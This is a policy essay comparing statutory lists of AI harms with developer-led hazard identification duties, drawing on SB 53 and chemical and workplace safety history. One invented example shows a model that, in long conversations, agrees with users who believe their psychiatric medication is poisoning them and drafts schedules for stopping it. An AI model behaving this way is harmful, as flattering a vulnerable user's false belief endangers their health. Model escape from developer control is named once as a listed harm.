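# Developer-led hazard identification duties as an alternative to statutory lists of AI harms

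## Two ways for a law to say which AI harms must be addressed

Legislatures have two main ways to specify which harms a developer must guard against under a law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They can write a harm list into the statute, in which case the developer may ignore anything outside the list under that law. Or they can impose a hazard identification duty, which requires the developer to find out what hazards its own systems create and to address them. Lawmakers faced the same choice long before AI when they regulated chemical plants and food factories, and many of the laws they wrote combine the two approaches. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also combines them by defining the kinds of catastrophe that count and leaving developers of the most capable models to work out whether their own models could cause one.

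Suppose a statute names three harms: help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks on power grids, and a model's escape from its developer's control. A company tests a new model for all three. The model is poor at biology, makes no progress in attacking a simulated grid, and shows no sign of evading supervision. But one tester, while checking something else, notices that in very long conversations the model tends to agree with users who believe their psychiatric medication is poisoning them, and sometimes drafts them a schedule for stopping it.

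Under the harm list, the company does not have to find out how often the behaviour behind this fourth harm occurs, record it, fix it or tell anyone about it. It may do so anyway, out of decency or fear of lawsuits, and other laws, such as consumer protection law, may still apply. But the regulator who enforces this statute has no grounds to object if the company releases the model unchanged.

Under a hazard identification duty, the company must act on the tester's remark. It has to establish who is exposed, estimate how often the model will behave this way and how badly people could suffer, choose a countermeasure and check that it works. The duty also covers the time before the remark. A company that never tested long conversations could be in breach for not looking, provided someone can show that it should have looked. Proving that a company failed to identify a risk it should have identified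 is much harder than proving that it skipped a test the statute required.

American chemical regulation had a gap of this kind. In 1984, a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, then investigated the American plants that made or used the same substance. It had exposure standards for certain toxic substances, but, as OSHA (1992) recounts, these concentrated on routine, daily exposure, and none specifically protected workers from a large release. OSHA responded with a regulation that requires companies to analyse their own processes for what could go wrong.

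AI bills have also taken both approaches. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* compares a Washington state bill, which dealt largely with bias and discrimination in government systems, with the proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required companies to identify "any likely material negative impact" on consumers. The federal bill still covered only automated systems that feed into important decisions about such things as jobs, housing and health care.

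### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety regulators distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury or loss. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is a hazard together with the likelihood and severity of that harm. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from the Irish workplace safety authority, gives the example of water spilled on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard. If a barrier keeps people out of the room, the hazard remains but the risk is minimal. Similarly, a model that writes working attack code is a hazard, and its developer can lower the risk by restricting who may use it, without changing what the model can do.

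Official definitions of risk differ slightly. The definition that HSA calls the most common includes only the likelihood of harm, although the same guidance also grades risks by the potential harm. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, defines risk as a function of both the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. The OPSS definition is safer to use for AI, because some of the events that worry legislators are improbable but would cause enormous harm, and likelihood alone would rank them below a common nuisance.

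Identification comes before this grading. Nobody can estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of, so a hazard missed during identification goes unnoticed in every later stage, even if the rest of the assessment is careful.

A duty holder is a company that must meet a safety duty. SB 53's duty holders are frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of these must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which the act defines as documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of mass casualties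 or billion-dollar damage from a single incident of a kind the act lists.

### Who names the hazards, who sets the limit, who checks

Debates over AI laws tend to conflate three choices: who names the hazards, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and who checks the work. A law can give each job to a different party, and older laws have done so in combinations that are rarely considered for AI.

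In 1958, Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law. Kaminski describes it as amounting to zero tolerance for any food additive that research showed might cause cancer. Congress thus chose the harm and set the acceptable risk at zero, but it relied on research to identify the forbidden additives instead of listing them.

Meat and poultry plants in the United States work under nearly the opposite arrangement, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes it in detail. The plant draws a flow chart of its production, identifies the hazards at every stage, and finds the points where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, the plant chooses its own limit, how often to measure, and what to do when a measurement is outside that limit. Government inspectors may read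 the plan and all the records and take their own samples. They do not approve the plan in advance, but they can later find the plant in violation because the plan was inadequate or because contaminated food left the building.

Massachusetts divides the jobs in another way in its law on toxic chemicals. Firms that use large quantities must analyse how the chemicals flow through their facilities and draw up a plan to use less. A state-authorized planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to follow it. Other regimes are stricter and require the operator to persuade the regulator with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

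Under SB 53, the legislature names the catastrophes, the developer sets the thresholds, and the state's Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version that would have required annual third-party audits of developers, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The act that the governor signed in September 2025 instead requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties. The legislature could have kept or dropped the audits without changing its definition of catastrophe, so how a law checks developers is a separate choice from which harms it names. The auditors would have examined whether developers complied with their own protocols, so a company whose protocol never mentioned long conversations could have passed.

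Many people object to letting an AI company decide how much danger the public should bear. A legislature can meet that objection and still require the company to search for hazards, by reserving the decision about acceptable risk for itself or for an agency.

### Where the two approaches fit among types of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it intervenes. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, specify the equipment a company must use or the steps it must take. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example, a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Performance standards govern the result. One example is a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, which the employer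 can meet by improving ventilation or switching to another chemical. Management-based regulation, such as HACCP, intervenes at the planning stage. It requires the company to plan for, assess and manage its risks but does not prescribe the measures. Liability applies only after someone has been hurt, when a court may order the company to pay.

A hazard identification duty is part of management-based regulation, where it is usually the first step of the plan. A harm list can be used with several types of regulation. A legislature that lists biological weapons, for example, can prescribe a particular filter, cap the model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, require a plan, or make the developer liable for any resulting harm. So a law that uses a list is not necessarily stricter than one that uses a hazard identification duty, because the obligations attached to a list can be very loose.

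Disclosure rules are hard to place in this scheme. Coglianese and Lazer count them as an elementary form of management-based regulation when they are meant to make managers more aware of the effects of their business. SB 53's short title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but the act goes well beyond disclosure because it requires large developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them.

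The 2003 analysis gives two conditions under which a government should prefer management-based regulation: the regulator finds it hard to measure the outcome it cares about, and companies differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technique suits them all. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum 2025) argues that general-purpose AI meets both. People use it in ways its developers did not expect, so a regulator has little hope of prescribing the right design for each use. Performance standards require someone to define the problem in advance and a way to test for it. Liability applies only after an injury, and the injured person may struggle to prove whether the developer, the data supplier, the firm that adapted the model or the user caused it. The paper therefore calls management-based regulation arguably the only strategy equipped for the variety of general-purpose AI.

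This is an argument by elimination, supported by evidence from other industries but not by any trial of such a law on AI developers. The earlier article was more cautious, describing the benefits as potential ones that arrive only if the regulator can get companies to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. The argument is also stronger against prescribing methods than against listing harms, because a legislature that doesn't know how to train a model safely can still know that it doesn't want the model to help anyone make nerve gas. The argument's objection to performance standards does apply to lists of harms, since both will be incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem beforehand.

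### Lists that trigger a duty and lists that direct the search

A law can use a list for two different purposes. One is to determine whether a duty applies at all. The American chemical-plant rule that followed Bhopal uses a list this way. According to the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the rule covers any process that involves a chemical in its Appendix A at or above a threshold quantity and, with some exceptions, any process with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one location. A plant with no such process owes no hazard analysis under the rule, even if it is badly run. The appendix does not list specific hazards, such as a stuck valve or a misread gauge, so a company with a covered process must work out for itself everything that could go seriously wrong in it. The company must also rank its covered processes by such things as the number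 of workers in danger and the record of past incidents.

The other device guides a company's search for harms once the duty applies. If the list is closed, the company examines the listed items and may stop there. An open list gives examples and leaves the company to identify other risks. According to Kaminski, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves companies to identify risks themselves and gives as examples discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and any other significant economic or social disadvantage. The government's guides to HACCP likewise give food companies non-binding examples of hazards.

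Under SB 53, computing power and revenue determine which developers must write a framework, and a closed list of catastrophes determines what the framework must address. The legislature changed both together late in the bill's passage. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and limited the framework duty to large frontier developers.

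The effect of a gap in the law depends on where it is. If the trigger is too narrow, some companies are never required to look for hazards. If a closed search list is too short, a company may search diligently and still have no duty to examine what goes wrong, as with the medication in the invented case. With an open list, the company has to think of hazards the list omits, and the regulator has to notice when the company misses one.

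Whether a law should leave hazard identification to developers depends partly on whether they know more than legislators, regulators or outside researchers about the hazards of their own models, including hazards that appear only after release. Schuett and colleagues, who recommend starting with broad principles under close oversight, assume that frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They add that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more detailed rules.

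A developer may know where to look for hazards but have little incentive to find them. Each hazard it records can cost it money and delay a product, and Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests do not match the public's. The test is whether the law gives a developer enough reason to search honestly when a short list of findings would be cheaper.

The remaining test is whether the regulator can contest omissions. Schuett and colleagues suppose that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. For a missing hazard, a regulator must be able to get enough information to notice the omission and have the legal authority to make the company look again.

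## How a harm list works and what it misses

A legislature that writes a harm list makes three decisions. It chooses which categories of danger count. It sets a threshold, such as an amount of damage or a quantity of a dangerous substance, to leave out minor cases. Then it excludes some cases that fit a category and exceed the threshold, perhaps because another law deals with them or because small businesses could not afford to comply. The duty applies only to the remaining cases. SB 53 follows this pattern, with listed kinds of incident, a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a few exceptions.

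Suppose a law requires AI developers to guard against cyberattacks on hospitals that would cause more than $10 million in damage, and exempts models offered only for research. The law's category leaves out a model that helps fraudsters steal pensioners' savings, because fraud is not an attack on a hospital. Its threshold leaves out a model that can shut down one small clinic for a day, at a cost of $200,000, even if attackers could do the same to a thousand clinics one after another. Its exclusion leaves out a model that could shut down every hospital in a city, if the developer offers that model only for research.

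These gaps have different causes. Legislators may leave out a category because they never thought of it. They choose thresholds and exclusions knowingly, but both can leave out more than they intended. A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, for instance by storing 9,900 pounds of a chemical when the law starts at 10,000. An exclusion can grow later if officials interpret a few words of it broadly.

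### The case for lists

With a list, a company can check in advance whether the law applies to it. OSHA's list of hazardous chemicals, for example, has a threshold of 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, a gas that farmers use as fertilizer. A warehouse owner can compare that figure with the stock records. Being able to check matters most to small firms, which may have nobody on staff who could identify the hazards without a list.

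Lists also let elected representatives choose priorities. Which dangers a society should pay to prevent is partly a question of values, and a list sets out the answer in a public text that people can comment on and challenge. In 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate at least 100 substances that could cause serious harm if accidentally released. As the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) recounts, Congress also told the agency to consider how badly a release would hurt people, how likely one was, and how much human exposure it could cause. EPA published a proposal, took comments and issued its list in 1994. Under a pure hazard identification duty, each company would have made those choices itself.

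A public process is open to industry too. EPA's 1994 list included high explosives as a class. The explosives manufacturers' trade association challenged the listing in court, arguing that other agencies' rules already controlled its members' products. EPA settled, and in 1998 it took the explosives off the list in exchange for the manufacturers' promise to help improve local emergency response.

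Lists also make reports comparable. Facilities under EPA's rule report accidents on the same terms, so the agency can count them. *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites EPA figures in which reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Nobody could produce such a series if every company defined its own hazards. But EPA's rules apply only to listed substances above their thresholds, as the agency's proposed rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) confirms, so the fall is not evidence about accidents involving other chemical hazards.

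Finally, a breach is easy to prove. The West Fertilizer Company, a Texas farm supplier whose facility exploded in 2013, had failed to renew a safety filing that was due in 2004, and EPA cited it in 2006. EPA had to show little more than that the deadline had passed without a renewal. The company also broke a Department of Homeland Security rule that required certain businesses holding 2,000 pounds or more of ammonium nitrate to report it, because terrorists can make bombs from it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company held up to 120,000 pounds and reported nothing. A regulator could prove that breach by comparing the amount held with the reporting threshold. But a regulator must first know that the company exists, and the Department did not know that West Fertilizer had any ammonium nitrate until the explosion. It issued no citation afterwards.

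### Two American lists of dangerous chemicals

The chemical industry has the best-documented record of what lists miss. In 1990, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress ordered OSHA to write rules to protect workers and EPA to write rules to protect the public. OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992, and EPA completed its Risk Management Program in 1996.

EPA's rule, like OSHA's, uses its list to determine which processes are covered and leaves companies to find the hazards of those processes. OSHA calls this a process hazard analysis. It must cover earlier incidents that could have turned catastrophic, the controls in place and what would happen if they failed, human error, where equipment is located on the site, and the possible effects on workers' health.

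Reactive chemicals are those that can explode, catch fire or give off toxic gas through a chemical reaction, alone or in contact with something else. To decide which ones to list, OSHA used a 1975 table in which the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, had rated the instability of 325 chemicals from 0 to 4. OSHA chose from those rated 3 or 4. The finished list had 137 entries, 38 of them included because they were highly reactive.

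The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) explains why this was a poor basis. The Association designed the ratings to help firefighters in an emergency. They describe how unstable a pure substance is by itself and, except for reactions with water, do not cover what happens when it meets another substance. The Association's staff testified in 2002 that the ratings were insufficient as the sole basis for a regulatory list.

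EPA gave up looking for a better criterion because it could find no inherent property that marks a chemical as dangerously reactive. It had workable definitions of toxicity and flammability, but its list contained no substance chosen for its reactivity. Whether a chemical reacts violently depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and the other substances in the tank. Two chemicals may each be safe to store but explode when mixed, and a list of single substances does not cover that hazard.

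### What the 2002 study found

The Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, tried to measure the consequences. Its staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, safety journals and insurance newsletters, for sudden, uncontrolled reactions that had caused, or could have caused, serious harm. They also surveyed companies and visited plants.

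The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found 167 serious incidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, and nearly 50 of the 167 affected the public through injuries, evacuations or orders to stay indoors. OSHA's standard did not cover the chemicals in half of the incidents. It covered them in 30 percent, and the investigators could not tell in the remaining 20 percent. EPA's rule did not cover the chemicals in 60 percent of the incidents and covered them in 20 percent. The Board concluded that lists of chemicals are "an inadequate approach for regulatory coverage of reactive hazards."

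The investigators counted incidents from before either rule existed, so the percentages show how far the lists would have reached but are weak evidence of how companies behaved under them. The investigators could check whether a chemical was covered but not whether the process was. A listed chemical might have been below its threshold, and an unlisted one might have been in a process that the rules covered because of something else. The study also doesn't compare accident rates. Unlisted chemicals vastly outnumber listed ones, so a defender of lists can fairly reply that even a well-chosen list would miss many accidents. That reply would be more persuasive if the listed chemicals had caused a large share of the incidents, but only about 10 percent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

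The most damaging result for the lists is that in over 90 percent of the incidents, the hazard was already documented in literature that anyone in the industry could consult. A lack of scientific knowledge therefore does not explain why the lists missed these hazards.

The same result is also evidence against expecting companies to find hazards when the law leaves it to them, because the companies could have read the literature too. Information on causes existed for only 37 of the incidents. Inadequate hazard identification contributed to 9 of those, inadequate evaluation to 16, and a previously unknown hazard to one. The Board also noted that neither agency's rule explicitly required employers to examine reactive hazards in their analyses, even for processes on the list.

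The lists in most AI bills name outcomes, such as mass casualties, which makes them less brittle than a list of chemicals. A law covering any explosion that kills more than 50 people applies whichever chemical caused it. Such a law still misses kinds of harm that it doesn't list, and its coverage depends more on where the legislature sets the threshold.

### The explosion at West

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first signs of fire, the ammonium nitrate in the warehouse detonated. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* puts the amount that detonated at 40 to 60 tons. Four school buildings, a nursing home and an apartment complex stood near the plant.

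Ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's list nor EPA's. OSHA had left it off even though its reactivity rating of 3 met the criterion OSHA used to choose reactive chemicals. EPA had considered reactive substances with explosive properties, including pure ammonium nitrate, in the early 1990s, but deferred a decision because it lacked a technical basis for estimating the effects beyond a plant's fence.

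The site also held about 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, which was on both lists. That was more than three times OSHA's threshold and would normally have required the company to carry out a process hazard analysis, but OSHA's standard exempts retail facilities. When OSHA issued the standard, it gave a gasoline station as an example of a retail facility. In later letters, it told companies that a facility counted as retail if more than half its income came from direct sales to end users. Farmers are end users, so a depot that sold mostly to farmers was exempt even if it stored tons of toxic gas in bulk tanks.

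The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that even if OSHA had listed ammonium nitrate before 2013, the retail exemption would have kept the standard from applying at West. The standard could have applied there only if OSHA had closed both the gap in the categories and the gap in the exclusions.

The Board argues that a hazard analysis for the ammonia would probably have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate stored close to the tanks. That is plausible, but the company's record under EPA's rule gives some reason to doubt it. EPA had no such exemption for West, and the company had to review the hazards of its ammonia. Its 2011 plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. The explosion two years later damaged the ammonia tanks, and a stronger blast could have released the gas over the town. Fire and explosion were therefore hazards to the listed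 substance too, and the company had missed them despite its legal duty to look for hazards.

### How far the general duty clauses filled the gap

OSHA also had rules for storing ammonium nitrate in a separate standard on explosives, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed them. *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016), from the farm news service DTN, reports that the Board found no evidence that OSHA had ever cited the West company under those rules before the explosion. The Board also reviewed government and industry guidance on ammonium nitrate and found only one document from before the explosion that referred to the rules, a 1997 EPA alert.

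The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use the clause where no specific standard addresses a hazard, so in principle the law covers a dangerous chemical even if it is missing from a list.

The word "recognized" severely limits the clause. OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry knew of the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. An industry standard is a common way to show both, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, there was none for managing reactive hazards in 2002. The clause therefore works best against well-known dangers and gives a company little reason to investigate dangers it only suspects. It also protects only an employer's own employees, so it is of limited use against an explosion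 that can destroy the surrounding neighbourhood.

EPA's own general duty clause, in the Clean Air Act, goes further. It requires owners of facilities with extremely hazardous substances to "identify hazards" from accidental releases "using appropriate hazard assessment techniques," to design and maintain a safe facility, and to limit the consequences of any release. This is a full hazard identification duty. It covers unlisted substances, and the agency can enforce it before anyone has been hurt.

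According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, EPA has rarely relied on the general duty clause for reactive chemicals. The Board's 2002 study found that EPA had used its power to issue emergency orders under the clause in only one case involving such chemicals. EPA complained in 2014 that the Board had misdescribed the scope and history of the agency's use of the clause. But EPA did not cite the West company under the clause for how it stored ammonium nitrate, although the Board thinks the agency probably could have. The Board adds that EPA itself does not claim the clause is as easy to apply as a regulation. For a listed substance, the agency checks a quantity and a filing, but under the clause it has to argue that the substance is extremely hazardous, that the company's search for hazards fell short, and that a competent search would have led to different precautions.

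A broad duty existed at West alongside the lists, and it changed little. This is evidence against the idea that a legislature can close the gaps in a narrow list by adding a sentence of general duty. It is weaker evidence against hazard identification duties, because neither general duty clause came with a routine of written analyses that inspectors could read and question before an accident.

### How long an addition takes

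Defenders of lists reply that regulators can add any harm a list misses, but how well this answers the objection depends on how quickly regulators make additions.

In April 1995 a fire and explosion struck Napp Technologies, a chemical company in New Jersey. Six labour unions then petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision of its standard to cover additional reactive chemicals. In February 1996, two chemical and oil industry trade associations opposed any change, arguing that it would greatly raise costs, many of them for small businesses, with little benefit. OSHA made no emergency revision. In October 1997, OSHA and EPA published their joint investigation of the accident, which recommended that both agencies review their lists.

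OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate and other highly reactive chemicals to its list in the late 1990s. It shelved the proposal in 2001, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*, and later cited limited resources and other priorities. In October 2002, the Board's study urged both agencies to widen their coverage, but neither had done so by the time of the West explosion more than ten years later. In the meantime, the Board investigated five other accidents involving reactive chemicals, which killed seven people.

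After the explosion, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in 2013. In July 2015, OSHA withdrew its broad interpretation of the retail exemption. The fertilizer industry estimated that this would bring more than 3,800 additional facilities under the standard, but a federal appeals court set the change aside in 2016 because OSHA had not gone through formal rulemaking. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked EPA to list ammonium nitrate. According to its *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*, it also asked OSHA either to list the chemical or to rewrite the neglected explosives standard so that it clearly covered the fertilizer's hazards.

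EPA amended its programme in 2017, rescinded most of the new accident prevention requirements in 2019, and restored and extended them in 2024. These changes mainly concerned the duties of facilities the rule already covered. In February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, EPA said it intended to evaluate adding ammonium nitrate to the list "in a future action," according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

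EPA has not taken that action. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. The proposal covers 14 subjects, including the definition of a retail facility, but it would not add any substances to the list or change EPA's general duty clause. Spencer Fane's law firm note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in August, and Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports that EPA expected to finish it late in the year. Ammonium nitrate is also still missing from OSHA's list. Thirteen years have passed since the explosion and 31 since the accident that prompted the unions' petition, while EPA took four years to remove explosives from its list.

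Some of the delay would have happened under any kind of law, because agencies run short of staff, industries resist new costs, and governments reverse each other's rules. A legislature could also shorten the delay by setting deadlines for reviewing the list. But until a hazard is listed, a company has no specific duty to deal with it, whereas under a hazard identification duty it would have one from the start.

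Even prompt additions would have left gaps in the list. One option OSHA drew from the unions' petition was to list every chemical with an instability rating of 1 or more. That would have put ammonium nitrate on the list well before 2013, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that it would have left out more than half of the chemicals involved in the 167 incidents.

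## How goal-setting safety regimes make operators find their own hazards

Britain also built its workplace safety law around a general duty, but it later required routine written hazard analysis, which the American clauses did not. It also made operators of some of the most dangerous sites submit their analysis to a regulator. Safety lawyers call this a goal-setting regime because the law states the result a company must reach and lets the company choose how to reach it.

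### What the Robens committee found wrong with detailed rules

Around 1970, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain. The government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the state-owned National Coal Board, to review the laws meant to protect workers, and the committee reported in 1972. Payne (2018), an Australian lawyer, later supplied the full report to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*.

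The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules covered different kinds of workplace, yet about five million workers had no statutory protection. Parliament had tended to legislate after each disaster and rarely removed old rules. Rules from 1902 on making felt hats and from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force. Ashton (2022) recounts in *Why Robens?* that regulations under the two main workplace acts took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen.

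The committee also thought the rules concentrated on the wrong things, because most dealt with physical conditions such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation. In 1966, factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, only 50 of which clearly involved a breach of the regulations. The inspectors did not think more regulations would have helped, because most accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

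That survey is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it looks. If a rule requiring machine guards works, accidents with unguarded machines become rare, and most of the remaining accidents are ones no rule addresses. The committee quoted the Chief Inspector of Factories saying that many once-common causes of serious accidents were now under control. The survey does show that writing more rules of the same kind would probably have achieved little.

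A case at Dudgeons Wharf involved a gap much like the one at West. Workers were to demolish empty tanks that had held myrcene oil, and the local fire brigade and a factory inspector tried to work out which rules applied. They still had no answer two weeks later, when an explosion occurred. The law on storing petroleum would have brought in specialists from the Explosives Inspectorate, but it did not cover myrcene. The committee was concerned that officials had spent their time on the legal question when they needed to find out who understood the danger, though it did not claim that the legal confusion caused the explosion.

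The committee proposed a single act setting out basic principles and a single national authority. It preferred codes of practice to regulations wherever possible. Employers would have to write down their safety policies and consult their workers. The committee placed the main responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them."

Trade unions had warned the committee that safety standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the committee's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Ashton replies to such critics that the committee intended a fairly formal system and did not want to leave companies alone. But it took most of its models from large firms that managed serious hazards, such as the oil company Esso. It accepted that the best managements needed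 no pressure, and hoped small pressures in the right direction would raise the others to their standard.

Robens recommended more self-regulation, but his own record made him a questionable advocate for trusting operators. He was running the Coal Board in 1966 when one of its tips slid down a mountain onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Robens blamed "natural unknown springs" beneath the tip, but Ashton notes that the springs turned out to be common knowledge. The Board had failed to deal with a hazard that its neighbours could have pointed out.

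### Weighing risk against cost

Parliament largely followed the committee in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable." It also created a similar duty towards non-employees, whom OSHA's general duty clause does not cover. These general duties replaced detailed rules, such as the safety historian Esbester's example of the size of guards on particular machines. An employer who buys a machine that no rule mentions still has to make it safe.

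The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator the act established, has published the guidance its inspectors use to interpret the duty. HSE notes that in 1993 the Court of Appeal interpreted "risk" in the duty to outsiders to mean the possibility of danger, so a company can break the law before it has hurt anyone.

"Reasonably practicable" gets its meaning from a coal mining case. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board answered that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains that a 1911 act required the mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable.

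The Court of Appeal decided in the widow's favour in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner could leave the risk alone only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

Suppose an unguarded conveyor belt would kill one worker every 200 years on average, and a guard would prevent nine in ten of those deaths. If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £9,000 a year, but it costs £20,000 a year. A firm that weighed costs and benefits equally would leave the belt unguarded. Under the *Edwards* test, the firm has to fit the guard unless a cost of about 2.2 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £900,000 a year, or 100 times the benefit, the firm could almost certainly refuse.

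HSE has no formula for where the line falls between those two figures. It thinks the ratio should be higher when the risk is greater, and that a risk of many people dying at once should count for more than a risk of the same number of separate deaths. A firm cannot argue that it is too poor to pay. If several precautions pass the test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as effective.

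The trade magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance, giving the lead judgment in the later case of *Baker*, objected to the test's requirement of gross disproportion. HSE's guidance still relies on that requirement.

Most employers never weigh the costs and risks themselves. For everyday hazards, they follow good practice that HSE has accepted, and HSE assumes that whoever established the practice has already done the weighing. But HSE also warns inspectors in its guidance that a practice can be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. This warning matters a great deal in a new industry, where companies mostly copy one another.

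### The duty to assess risks in writing

*Edwards* concerned roof falls, a hazard every mine owner knows about, so the test did not have to deal with hazards that a company had failed to notice. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which replaced a 1992 version, do cover unnoticed hazards. They require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its workers and to other people its work may affect. An employer with five or more employees must record the significant findings. Every employer must review the assessment if circumstances change significantly or if it has reason to think the assessment is no longer valid.

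HSE describes the assessment as a sequence in which the employer identifies the hazards, works out who they might harm and how, evaluates the risk from each, and decides whether the existing precautions are enough. The assessment should cover the whole system, because an employer who examines one room or one hour at a time can miss hazards that arise between them. The employer should also imagine specific people who might be exposed, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest a chemical plant.

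Because a risk assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", an inspector can object to what it leaves out. For example, a bakery's assessment would be insufficient if it carefully covered ovens, mixers and wet floors but omitted flour dust, which can cause asthma and, in a dense enough cloud, explode.

HSE expects employers to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because requiring them to address every conceivable hazard would be burdensome and largely useless. If an event is foreseeable but unlikely, such as an earthquake, the employer has to consider how bad the consequences would be. This works well for bakeries, where a century of accidents has established what is foreseeable. With a new technology, the company and the regulator could disagree about which hazards are foreseeable before they considered cost.

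### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On the evening of July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. Light liquid fuel leaked out and exploded. The fire burst the high-pressure gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land.

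Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and reported in November 1990. He found that workers routinely departed from the permit system meant to tell each shift what maintenance was under way. Consultants had warned Occidental, the operator, that a long high-pressure gas fire could destroy the platform, but managers did not act because they considered such a fire too unlikely. Government inspectors had visited shortly before the disaster, but Cullen considered their inspections too superficial to test how Occidental managed safety.

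Occidental therefore knew about the worst hazard on its platform, but it had no process that forced it to work through the implications, and nobody outside the company asked to see its reasoning. Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and that HSE take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Large chemical sites on land had been filing similar reports since the 1980s. A Royal Academy of Engineering (1996) lecture on safety law after Robens explained the underlying idea that companies have to look systematically for what could cause harm, instead of guarding only against the last accident, because history is unlikely to repeat itself exactly.

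The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the recommendation into law. The operator describes the installation, what it does and how many people are aboard, and then has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident. The regulations' definition of a major accident includes fires, explosions, serious structural damage and helicopter collisions. It also covers any other event from the work that could kill or seriously injure five or more people.

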